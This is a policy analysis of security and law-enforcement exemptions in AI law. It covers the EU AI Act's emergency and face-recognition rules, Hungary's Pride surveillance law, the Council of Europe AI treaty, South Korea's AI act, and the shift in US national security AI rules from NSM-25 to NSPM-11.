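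The July 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council let public bodies, including the police, refer to or copy relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment when they complete the rights assessment. This will save some duplicated work, but police might reuse a document about the handling of personal data to answer broader questions, such as whether cameras will discourage people from attending a protest.

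### A refusal, hour by hour

Suppose that in March 2028, after the main duties for high-risk AI systems have begun to apply, a gunman opens fire at a railway station and escapes. The police have his picture and a new live face recognition system, but its maker has not finished the conformity assessment. Their country permits live face recognition, and the police had already completed the fundamental rights assessment that Article 5 requires even in an emergency.

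| Time since the system started | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Tuesday, 19:00) | Police search for the gunman on live cameras at six stations | Nobody has to approve yet, because both urgency clauses apply |
| 3 hours (Tuesday, 22:00) | The system wrongly matches a commuter who is wearing a similar jacket. Officers arrest him, search his flat and copy the contents of his phone | Police may not base an arrest solely on the match |
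| 20 hours (Wednesday, 15:00) | Police ask a judge and the market surveillance authority for approval | The deadline for asking the judge is 24 hours. The request to the authority must come without undue delay |
| 26 hours (Wednesday, 21:00) | The judge approves the search until Friday night | The police may continue while the authority considers their other request |
| 64 hours (Friday, 11:00) | The authority refuses, because the company has no test results for poorly lit stations | Police must stop immediately and discard all results and outputs |

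In this example the police obey every rule and still run an inadequate system for 64 hours. The judge decides that looking for the gunman justifies live face recognition, but does not test the software. The authority examines the software and finds the evidence insufficient only almost three days after the search began. If the judge had refused on Wednesday evening, the search would have ended after 26 hours and the police would have had to delete the camera data too.

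The order to discard the results would still stop the police from keeping a record of who passed through six stations that week and from using the matches in later investigations. For the thousands of travellers who were scanned but not stopped, that may be most of the remedy they need.

It would do much less for the commuter. He has spent a night in a cell, and officers have searched his home, perhaps while his neighbours watched. The officers still know what they read on his phone. If they found messages about an unrelated crime, the Act does not settle whether they must discard those messages as "results" of the system, or whether a court may accept them as evidence. That would depend on national criminal procedure. The police may also have sent his name to a force in another country, and Article 46 does not require them to recall it.

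Deleting the results can even harm a person the system matched wrongly. He would want the record to prove the error when complaining or claiming compensation, and the authority would want it to find out why the system failed. The Act does not explain how the duty to keep logs for six months fits with an order to discard results immediately. A government could solve this by letting an independent body keep a sealed copy that police cannot open, but the Act does not require it to.

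### Why Article 46 has little to do before December 2027

Article 46 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties it relaxes do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay covers the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk, set their requirements and impose duties on makers and users. It does not cover the part containing Article 46, so a market surveillance authority could now exempt a company from an assessment that is not yet required.

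The postponement thus allows more than the emergency rule does. To use an unassessed high-risk system under Article 46, a police force would need exceptional reasons, a finding that the system met the requirements, and a review by the Commission and other member states. Until December 2027, it can buy the same system without any of these, as long as it follows the Act's bans and data protection law.

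Many police forces may not need Article 46 for some years after that. The transition rules give systems already on the market and intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly first. A force that buys its software in 2027 might not have to consider a derogation for almost three years.

The amending law did not change Article 46, Article 49 or the exceptions for live face recognition, but it shortened one kind of entry in the register. A company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system's use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it must register that decision. It no longer has to summarise its reasons in the register or name the countries where it sells the system. It must still document its reasons, and national authorities can ask to see them.

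Outsiders will find it hard to learn whether any authority has granted a derogation. Article 46 requires notice to the Commission and other governments, but it creates no public list, and a lack of news reports would not show that none had been granted.

By contrast, Article 5's ban on live face recognition and its exceptions have applied since February 2025. The first serious test of their limits came in March 2025.

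### Hungary and the limits of public security

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament voted 136 to 27 to ban Pride events and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Euronews (2025) reported that the governing parties had submitted the bill only a day earlier and that people at a banned event faced fines of up to about €500. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, pointed out that police could also use face recognition to identify unknown perpetrators of any petty offence, and called this a disproportionate restriction of rights.

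The Hungarian government said the changes to the law protected children from assemblies that broke the country's child protection rules, according to the law firm CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*. TRT World's *Hungary bans 'pride march' for violating child protection laws* reported that government spokesman Zoltán Kovács announced that public displays of homosexuality were now a child protection concern.

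Other critics objected to the ban and the surveillance. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025* described the law as allowing "blanket use" of face recognition. According to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026), the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner and the UN's human rights spokesperson criticized the assembly ban. In a European Parliament debate on 2 April 2025, a speaker named the wider use of face recognition as one of the serious concerns about the law (European Parliament, 2025).

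If police had used live face recognition to find people at a banned march, none of the exceptions in Article 5 would have covered it. Attending a march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, and an offence punishable by a fine does not meet the threshold of four years in custody. A government cannot avoid this by calling the march a threat to public security, because public security in general is not one of the three purposes the article allows.

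The argument is less clear if police film the march and search the pictures a week later. The ban covers only systems that identify people in real time or after a short delay. From December 2027, Article 26 will restrict searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a particular suspect will need approval from a judge or similar authority, which they must request within 48 hours if they did not have it beforehand. They will not need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence, and Hungarian police could say they are doing this with pictures of unknown marchers. Article 26 will also prohibit untargeted searches with no link to a criminal offence, so the case might depend on whether a petty offence counts as a criminal one.

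"Public security" would matter more if a government tried to rely on Article 46 to use an unassessed system at such a march. The government could argue that enforcing any prohibition is a matter of public security. The better argument is that Article 46 also requires the reasons to be exceptional. The organisers of Budapest Pride notified the police of the 2026 march a month in advance, and an event known that far ahead is no reason to skip the assessment. Still, the national authority would decide first, and the 15-day objection period could end well after the march.

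The Commission's court case against Hungary concerned the 2021 child protection law, which predates the AI Act. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice found that the law's restriction on showing minors content about homosexuality or gender identity broke EU law. The assembly ban relied on that restriction. According to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026), the ban and the face recognition rules were still in force that June, when six rights groups asked a new government to repeal them. The groups argued that the face recognition rules were obviously meant to frighten people away from Pride in Budapest and Pécs. If so, the rules could have worked even if police never used a camera and therefore had no data to delete.

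On 13 October 2026 parliament approved a bill to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law (Lavers, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from 'child protection' law*). Brussels welcomed the deletion (Euronews, 2026, *Elfogadta a parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt*). Human rights advocates praised the reform but still saw decisive gaps (Bayer, 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). Removing the provisions takes away the original reason for banning Pride, but it does not by itself narrow a face recognition power that covers every petty offence. To narrow it, the six groups had separately asked parliament to restore the earlier face recognition law and then consult the public on how serious an offence must be before police may use the technology.

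## Exemptions in the Council of Europe treaty and other AI laws

The EU's AI Act is law in 27 countries. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation whose 46 members include Ukraine and the United Kingdom, has written an AI treaty for a wider group. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped negotiate it. Both the treaty and the AI Act have exclusions for national security and defence, but only the treaty attaches a condition to its national security exclusion.

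### What the treaty asks of governments

The treaty obliges governments to make sure that AI systems respect the human rights they have already accepted, but it creates no new rights. Governments must have measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, document those risks and, where appropriate, require testing before first use (Council of Europe, 2024). When a system could significantly affect human rights, the people affected must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. An independent body must oversee compliance. Governments must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses they consider incompatible with human rights or democracy.

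These duties leave governments a lot of room. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), governments can fulfil them through existing laws, administrative measures and even non-binding guidance. The United Kingdom, which has signed the treaty but has no general AI statute, could therefore rely partly on its data protection law. That law has its own limits where security work is concerned, and the Clearview case showed how hard it can be to tell where they lie.

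The treaty covers public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf. For other private firms, governments may apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces this approach to public and private users to the treaty's negotiation within the Council of Europe.

### National security and national defence

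Under the national security exclusion in Article 3(2), a government "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's own democratic institutions and processes. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

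The national security exclusion is optional, so a government could apply the treaty to its intelligence services, and the treaty would then set the standard. Governments have no such choice about defence, which is outside the treaty's scope. A country could still write the same duties into its own military rules, because the treaty allows wider protection than it requires, but those duties would rest on national law alone.

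The drafters took the treaty's defence wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's remit. The explanatory report adds that international law still covers military AI. Despite the Statute's wording, the European Court of Human Rights has heard cases about military operations, including those of British forces in Iraq.

The two articles don't define "national security" or "national defence", and a government has some reason to prefer the defence exclusion because it has no conditions. Suppose an army's intelligence unit uses AI to map the contacts of a domestic protest group. The government might call this national defence because soldiers do the work. Monitoring civilians at home is better seen as a matter of national security at most, and perhaps only ordinary policing, but the treaty provides no court to settle the question.

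The treaty's national security exclusion is also broader than the AI Act's, because it lacks the word "exclusively" and covers activities "related to" protecting national security interests. The explanatory report narrows it by excluding activities only "if and insofar" as they have that connection, so a dual-use system stays within the treaty for its other uses. If an intelligence service and a benefits office share a program that detects false identities, the treaty still covers the benefits office's use of it.

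According to its explanatory report, the treaty covers regular law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, but only as far as national security interests are "not at stake". Detectives investigating a bomb plot could plausibly claim that such interests are at stake. The treaty could therefore exempt police from its duties in the investigations where they are most likely to use intrusive tools, though police in the EU would normally still have to follow the AI Act's rules for law enforcement.

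Another exclusion covers research and development before a system is available for use. It does not apply when testing could interfere with human rights, so the treaty would cover a company testing face recognition on real travellers. If an intelligence service ran the same trial to protect national security, its government could exempt the trial under Article 3(2).

### What the condition can enforce

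Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". That is accurate for the treaty's own duties, since a government may set all of them aside. Only the exemption's condition remains, and its value depends on what it adds to existing law.

According to the explanatory report, national security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Where the relevant treaties require it, they must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The report's opening paragraphs state that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

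A domestic intelligence service might use AI to rank people by how likely they are to join a violent movement. If the software mistakes a teacher for someone else, border officers could question her every time she travels.

If the treaty applied in full, her government would need measures to assess the software's risks and document its effects on people's rights. An independent body would oversee compliance, and she would have a way to complain. With the exclusion, she can still argue that the surveillance has no legal basis or is disproportionate. In a Council of Europe country, she could eventually take that argument to the European Court of Human Rights. She would have that right even without the AI treaty, because it comes from the European Convention on Human Rights.

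Under the remaining test, a court would examine whether the service was justified in ranking people, and might never look closely at whether the software ranked them accurately. Accuracy is still relevant, because it is hard to call an unreliable tool necessary. But the teacher would have to prove that the software was unreliable without the test results and risk documents that the treaty was meant to produce.

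The condition may do more to protect democratic institutions, because it is harder for individuals to go to court over harm to them. An intelligence service that used AI to flood an election campaign with fake messages against the opposition would clearly breach it. However, the explanatory report ties this part of the condition to democratic processes "as provided for in their domestic legislation". If national law lets a parliamentary committee inspect intelligence files, a service that used AI to evade the committee would breach the condition, but a country with no such committee would not have to create one.

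It is also unclear what happens if a government breaches the condition. On a strict reading, the government loses the exclusion, and all the treaty's duties apply to the activity. The explanatory report's statement that exempt activities "must" respect international law gives this reading some support. But the report bases that duty on other human rights treaties, and Article 21 already preserves existing rights. The phrase "with the understanding that" reads more naturally as a record of commitments governments have made elsewhere than as a condition whose breach would make the treaty apply.

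Even the strict reading would be hard to enforce. The treaty has no court of its own, so governments that disagree about its meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. The Conference of the Parties, where member governments meet, can help and can make recommendations on interpretation. Each government must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, but only on how it has carried out its duties covering public authorities and private firms. Nobody has to report how often a government relied on Article 3(2), or for what purpose.

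The condition can also weaken in an emergency. The treaty has no derogation clause of its own, but the condition refers to "applicable" international law. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government depart from many rights, though never from the ban on torture, during a war or a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. If a government validly suspended part of the right to privacy, the AI treaty's condition would presumably cover only the part still in force.

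### Why the treaty has a security exclusion at all

CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs, starts from the European Convention on Human Rights, which every country must ratify to join the Council of Europe. The European Convention has no general exclusion for national security. Governments may limit some rights to protect security, but a court can then ask them to justify the limit.

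The AI treaty could have followed this model. Its duties are general enough for an intelligence service to carry out in secret. A service could classify its risk assessments, and the treaty already requires informing affected people only "where appropriate and applicable". The need for secrecy alone is therefore a weak reason to exclude these services altogether.

Diplomacy is a better explanation. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* described the exclusions as the usual ones needed to satisfy multiple nations. The United States and Japan are not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and a treaty that exposed their intelligence services to independent oversight and international reporting would have been difficult for them to sign. The treaty also forbids almost all reservations, which let a country opt out of particular provisions when it joins. A government with doubts about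 intelligence oversight therefore could not have exempted only itself, so the exclusion had to be in the text for everyone. This compromise allowed more countries to consider joining but gave the strictest governments no stronger commitment from the others.

### Ratification

The treaty is not yet in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed only one ratification in late October.

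Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. If all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

No EU country has signed the treaty individually. The EU signed for matters within its own competence, and a recital in the proposed EU decision on the treaty, reproduced by EU Monitor, repeats that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's ratification may therefore never bind French or German intelligence services to the condition in Article 3(2). They remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

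The same recital names the AI Act as the main EU law for implementing the treaty and notes that the Act also excludes national security. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private firms through the AI Act. The Act's exclusion lacks the treaty's condition, so neither the Act nor the EU's declaration imposes that condition on a contractor working exclusively for an intelligence service.

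When Ukraine signed the treaty in May 2025, it declared that the treaty would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until the aggression had ended and Ukraine had regained full control of its border and restored constitutional order there. Unlike Article 3's exemptions for national security and defence, which have no end point, this one depends on territory rather than purpose and ends when those conditions are met.

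### South Korea's exclusion by decree

South Korea has not signed the treaty but has its own general AI law. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). According to a summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, Article 4(2) excludes AI "developed or used solely" for defence or security, and a presidential decree specifies which purposes count.

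The word "solely" in the Korean law resembles the AI Act's "exclusively" and should keep most dual-use products within the law. A firm that sold the same camera software to an intelligence agency and an airport could not claim the product had only a security purpose. But the word "developed", which EU lawmakers dropped from their own text, could widen the exclusion. A Korean company might argue that a system built solely for the army stays exempt after a civilian agency adopts it. A regulator should resist that argument because it would defeat the apparent purpose of "solely".

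The decree lets the executive specify which purposes qualify. This has an advantage over the EU's approach, because a company can consult a list instead of guessing how a court would define national security. But the government whose agencies benefit from the exclusion also decides what it covers, and can change the decree without asking parliament to amend the act.

The Korean act puts stricter duties on "high-impact" AI, including several uses that another country might treat as security matters, such as biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests, and the safe operation of nuclear facilities. Police using face recognition to find a suspect would therefore be exempt only if their work fit the defence or security exclusion, and its sensitivity alone would not be enough.

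When the exclusion applies, it mainly removes the duties on transparency and safety, the responsibilities of businesses using high-impact AI, and the provisions on impact assessment. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) list all of these, but they list no chapter or article setting replacement rules for defence or intelligence AI, so any substitute has to come from other laws or from the agencies' internal rules.

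The Korean act's exclusion for defence and security removes fewer safeguards than its EU counterpart because the act contains fewer. The civil society groups APC and Jinbonet (2025) criticised the act for this exclusion, and also for banning no AI practices, setting weak penalties and providing inadequate remedies. Fines reach only 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Such a fine would be a minor cost for a large defence contractor even if the act applied. Narrowing the exclusion without strengthening the remedies would give only modest protection to a person wrongly flagged by a security system.

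The table puts the six questions to the treaty's two exclusions and the South Korean one.

| Question | Treaty: national security | Treaty: national defence | South Korea: defence and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invokes it? | The government, which may choose to apply the treaty instead | Nobody has to; the subject is enough | Nobody has to, if the sole purpose is one the decree specifies |
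| On what grounds? | A connection to protecting its national security interests | Any matter relating to national defence | AI developed or used solely for a specified purpose |
| Who must approve? | Nobody under the treaty | Nobody under the treaty | The executive specifies the purposes by decree |
| How long does it last? | As long as the connection lasts | No limit | As long as the system and the decree still match |
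| Who learns of it? | Nobody; the reporting duty does not extend to it | Nobody | Readers of the decree learn which purposes qualify |
| What follows a refusal? | No one can refuse; another government can only seek a settlement | No one can refuse | A system outside the decree must follow the act |

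## The separate US rules for national security AI

The United States has no general AI statute from which to exclude the military. The rules for the federal government's own AI come mostly from the president and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies spend and manage. Since 2020, the civilian rules have excluded national security systems. For a time, the US also had a published set of replacement rules for military and intelligence AI, which South Korea's act lacks. President Trump rescinded the US rules on 5 June 2026 and ordered officials to write new ones.

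### Where the civilian rules stop

US law defines a national security system as an information system used for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command or weapons, or one that is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine administrative systems such as payroll do not qualify as critical to a mission. A system that an agency always protects as classified also counts, whatever its function.

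The national security exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on what the AI is used for, while the American one depends on which information system the AI belongs to. This makes the American boundary easier to identify but also easier to move. If a department moved a model for spotting suspicious payments from its ordinary network to a classified one, the civilian rules might no longer apply, even though the model did the same job.

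Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set principles for civilian uses of AI and left defence and national security uses to principles the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had adopted for themselves. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led to two sets of rules. For civilian uses, OMB's March 2024 memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required minimum practices for AI that affects the public's rights and safety. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explains that section 4.8 of the order called for a separate memorandum on military and intelligence AI.

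When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order. That April, OMB director Russell Vought replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. A footnote refers agencies to other policies for such systems, including the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and the directive on autonomous weapons.

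M-25-21 also exempts intelligence agencies from its minimum practices even for systems that are not national security systems, though it encourages them to comply. An intelligence agency could therefore screen job applicants with ordinary commercial software, and M-25-21 would not require it to test the software first. The Pentagon has no such exemption, so a military hospital that used a model to read scans would probably have to follow the practices, although the Pentagon would not have to list the model in a public inventory.

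### What civilian agencies must do

Trump later named M-25-21 as a model for the new national security AI rules. M-25-21's main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

For example, M-25-21 presumes that a model is high-impact if a benefits agency uses it to identify suspected fraud. The agency must test the model before using it and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the quality of the data and the effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the model must look for gaps in the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the remaining risk. Once the model is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. The agency must also give claimants a way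 to send feedback and, when appropriate, access to human review and a chance to appeal.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. But a pilot is exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it and it is limited in scale and duration, though M-25-21 sets no maximum for either. The Chief AI Officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the waiver process and much of the risk management carried over from the Biden-era memorandum.

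### The national security framework of 2024

On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), usually called NSM-25. It ordered a public framework as the counterpart to M-24-10, the civilian rules, and as consistent with them as possible. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required every federal use of AI to fall under either M-24-10 and its successors or the framework itself.

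The framework prohibited nine kinds of AI use. Some prohibitions were firm. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Others still left agencies with broad discretion. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. They could not profile or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, but an agency might have needed only one further reason to track activists, such as their contact with a foreign embassy. The ban on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech added little to existing law.

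The framework set conditions for high-impact uses. It presumed a use to be high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat. Department heads could add to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses and had to publish their additions, with classified annexes where needed. The Pentagon's directive continued to govern AI in autonomous weapons.

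Twelve minimum practices applied to high-impact AI. Before using a system, an agency had to write down its purpose, benefits and possible failures, show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and check the quality of the data. It was not supposed to proceed unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. The agency also had to test the system in a realistic setting and look for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Someone not directly involved in development had to evaluate the system, though only "to the extent practicable". Other practices covered training, overreliance on AI by staff, channels for reporting misuse, and continued monitoring.

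The framework was in some respects as demanding as the civilian track, but it gave fewer protections to the people affected. Federal employees could expect notice when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, a way to dispute it. People outside the government had no equivalent. The framework only suggested that oversight officials consider ensuring that their agency had adequate complaint procedures.

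Breaking Defense (2024) described the package as regulating sensitive uses rather than banning them, and noted that agencies could waive some or all of the safeguards. Agencies could waive the minimum practices but not the nine prohibitions. The table compares these waivers with the civilian waivers in M-25-21, which remain in force.

| Question | M-25-21, civilian | 2024 framework, rescinded |
|---|---|---|
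| Who invokes it? | The agency's Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The same |
| On what grounds? | Following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | Similar grounds, or exceptionally grave damage to national security |
| Who must approve? | Nobody else, but other relevant officials take part | Nobody else, but the officer must consult civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials |
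| How long does it last? | No maximum; the officer must certify each year that it is still valid | One year, renewable without limit |
| Who learns of it? | OMB within 30 days; the public normally gets a summary of each waiver and its justification | The department head and the president's national security adviser within three days; the public gets yearly totals |
| What follows a refusal? | The agency follows the practice or stops using the AI | The agency must follow the practice before using the AI |

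Senior officials learned of the national security waivers faster, but the public learned much less about them. Under both sets of rules, the Chief AI Officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. An officer whose superiors want a system running by next month has an incentive to find that testing would impede critical operations. Having to report a waiver to the White House within three days might discourage a poorly justified one, but only if the White House wants the practices followed.

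The framework may never have had much effect. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following its practices, and by then Trump had been in office for three months. Vought issued M-25-21 three weeks before the deadline. The footnote in M-25-21 on policies for national security systems did not mention the framework, even though it was still in force.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) immediately rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new policy has four pillars. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Adaptation means that agencies use commercial or open-source AI where possible and build their own where it is not. Assurance covers testing, security and control over the technology, including limits on what vendors can do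 to a system after selling it. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

The testing requirement belongs to the assurance pillar. Agencies must use "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and their AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11 defines each of these terms, with reliability, for instance, meaning a system's ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". These are sensible engineering goals, but they have little to do with the people a system affects. A model that dependably singled out everyone who had attended a protest would be reliable if that was what the agency required. Protection for those people would have to come from the accountability pillar.

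Under that pillar, agencies may not build or use AI that censors free speech or has an ideological slant built into it, and they may not turn AI to "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban binds agencies immediately, but what it prohibits depends on other law. If a statute permits an agency to search a set of messages, the ban does not stop the agency from searching them with AI, even if AI lets it read a million messages where analysts once read a few hundred. The 2024 framework also relied on existing law for some of its bans, but it required extra checks on lawful surveillance that it listed as high-impact.

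Like its predecessor, NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. The 2024 framework had the same disclaimer in a footnote, and M-25-21 states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. Under any of these policies, someone wrongly flagged by a government model would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

### The policies due in September

NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to other documents. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems, with implementation and reporting requirements. The committee is an interagency body that mainly handles cybersecurity, and another June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, set out its structure. A classified annex was due on the same date. The Pentagon and the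 intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods to the White House. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), they will publish these methods only "where appropriate".

By early December 2026 the White House did not appear to have announced either the governance policy or the annex. This is only weak evidence that they do not exist, because the annex is secret by design and the committee could have circulated the policy within government. NSM-25 also had a secret annex, but Biden's White House published the framework alongside that memorandum, so outsiders could read the main safeguards.

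Trump withdrew the old rules at once and gave officials three months to replace them, so for at least part of that time agencies may have had no government-wide list of prohibited uses or required practices. Surveillance law still applied, as did any internal policies that did not depend on NSM-25. It is less clear whether the guidance that NSM-25 had told each department to write for itself still applied, because "associated guidance" could mean the framework alone or everything that followed from it.

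The best clue to what the new policy will contain is the instruction that it "maximize consistency" with the civilian rules, including M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Read generously, this could restore most of what the framework required, since M-25-21 requires testing, impact assessments and an internal reviewer. It could also improve on the framework by adding appeals. But M-25-21 exempts intelligence agencies from those practices, so OMB and the committee could copy the exemption and still claim to be consistent.

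The White House's AI policy has since moved closer to the intelligence agencies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that in late September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord, and that the vice president stressed a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had taken over the White House's AI portfolio and would lead a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton knows the work these rules govern, but he also leads the agencies they are supposed to restrain, and would find it awkward to press for checks those agencies consider a nuisance.

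### One surveillance model under both sets of rules

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts the messages of targets abroad, including those they exchange with people living in the United States. The agency wants a model to read all the messages and flag Americans and other US residents who may pose a threat, so that analysts can pass their names to the FBI. Under either set of AI rules, surveillance law governs whether the NSA may collect and search the messages. The AI rules determine what checks the model must undergo.

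Those checks matter because even an accurate model can make many mistakes when real threats are rare. For example, the messages might involve one million people in the United States, of whom 100 are dangerous. If the model finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are dangerous. An engineer could truthfully call the model 99% accurate, and a supervisor who heard only that figure might treat a flag as near proof.

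Under the 2024 framework, this model would have been presumed high-impact because it classifies people as possible national security threats in a way that could affect their liberty. The agency would have had to compare it with other methods, and the 10,000 false flags would have belonged in the agency's written assessment. The agency would also have had to check whether the model made more mistakes about some groups, such as people who write in a mixture of Arabic and English.

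| Check on the model | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on whom it may flag | No profiling based solely on the exercise of constitutional rights | No unlawful or unauthorised surveillance, and no censorship | Any guidance on lawful but intrusive uses |
| Testing | In a realistic setting before use | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification | The methods and the standard a model must meet |
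| Written assessment of benefits and risks | Required | No mention | Whether the governance policy requires one |
| Error rates for different groups | Required where applicable | No mention | Whether the governance policy or testing methods cover them |
| Evaluation by someone outside the development team | Required where practicable | No mention | Whether the governance policy requires it |
| Human control | Trained operators and appropriate oversight of decisions | Staff training; commanders and agency heads are accountable | Whether an analyst must review each flag |
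| Waivers of safeguards | One year, renewable, with reports to the White House | No procedure | Whether agencies can grant them, and who would know |
| Reports outside the agency | Yearly inventory to the national security adviser; public total of waivers | Left to the governance policy | What agencies must report, and to whom |
| Notice or appeal for the person flagged | None | None | Whether the governance policy copies M-25-21's appeals |

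The NSA may still run a check marked "No mention" in the third column. A competent team would measure false flags whether or not the president told it to, since 10,000 useless leads would waste a great deal of the FBI's time. The agency has less reason of its own to care about harms that don't affect its work. If the model flags a graduate student and border officers question her on every trip, the NSA may never hear about it.

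The framework also had gaps. The Chief AI Officer could have waived the comparison between groups for a year and then renewed the waiver. The public would have seen the waiver only as part of a yearly total, and the student would have learned nothing. The main difference from NSPM-11 is that the framework required officials to put any decision to skip a check in writing and report it to the White House. NSPM-11 holds commanders responsible for the outcome, but its published text does not specify which questions they should ask beforehand.

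### How experts have judged the change

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected most to the loss of the framework. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argued that NSPM-11 affirms constitutional rights in words but gives agencies little information on how to respect them. This criticism will stand unless the governance policy supplies that information, and a policy that remained secret would only partly answer it.

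EPIC also criticised NSPM-11's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States. The surveillance ban is not limited to citizens, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute that protects permanent residents. But an analyst who took the wording as a guide might handle a permanent resident's messages less carefully than a citizen's.

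The White House gave three reasons for the change. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

The complaint about bureaucracy is plausible, because twelve practices, a governance board and a yearly inventory take time. But agencies could get waivers when a practice impeded critical work, and neither document names a system that the rules delayed. "Ideological mandates" may refer to passages such as the one telling Chief AI Officers to promote equity and inclusion. Measuring whether a model misreads some groups more often than others is harder to dismiss as ideology, because it helps find errors. The complaint about vendors doesn't fit NSM-25's text well, since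 the memorandum called for more competition and a wide range of suppliers, but agencies may have become dependent on one company anyway.

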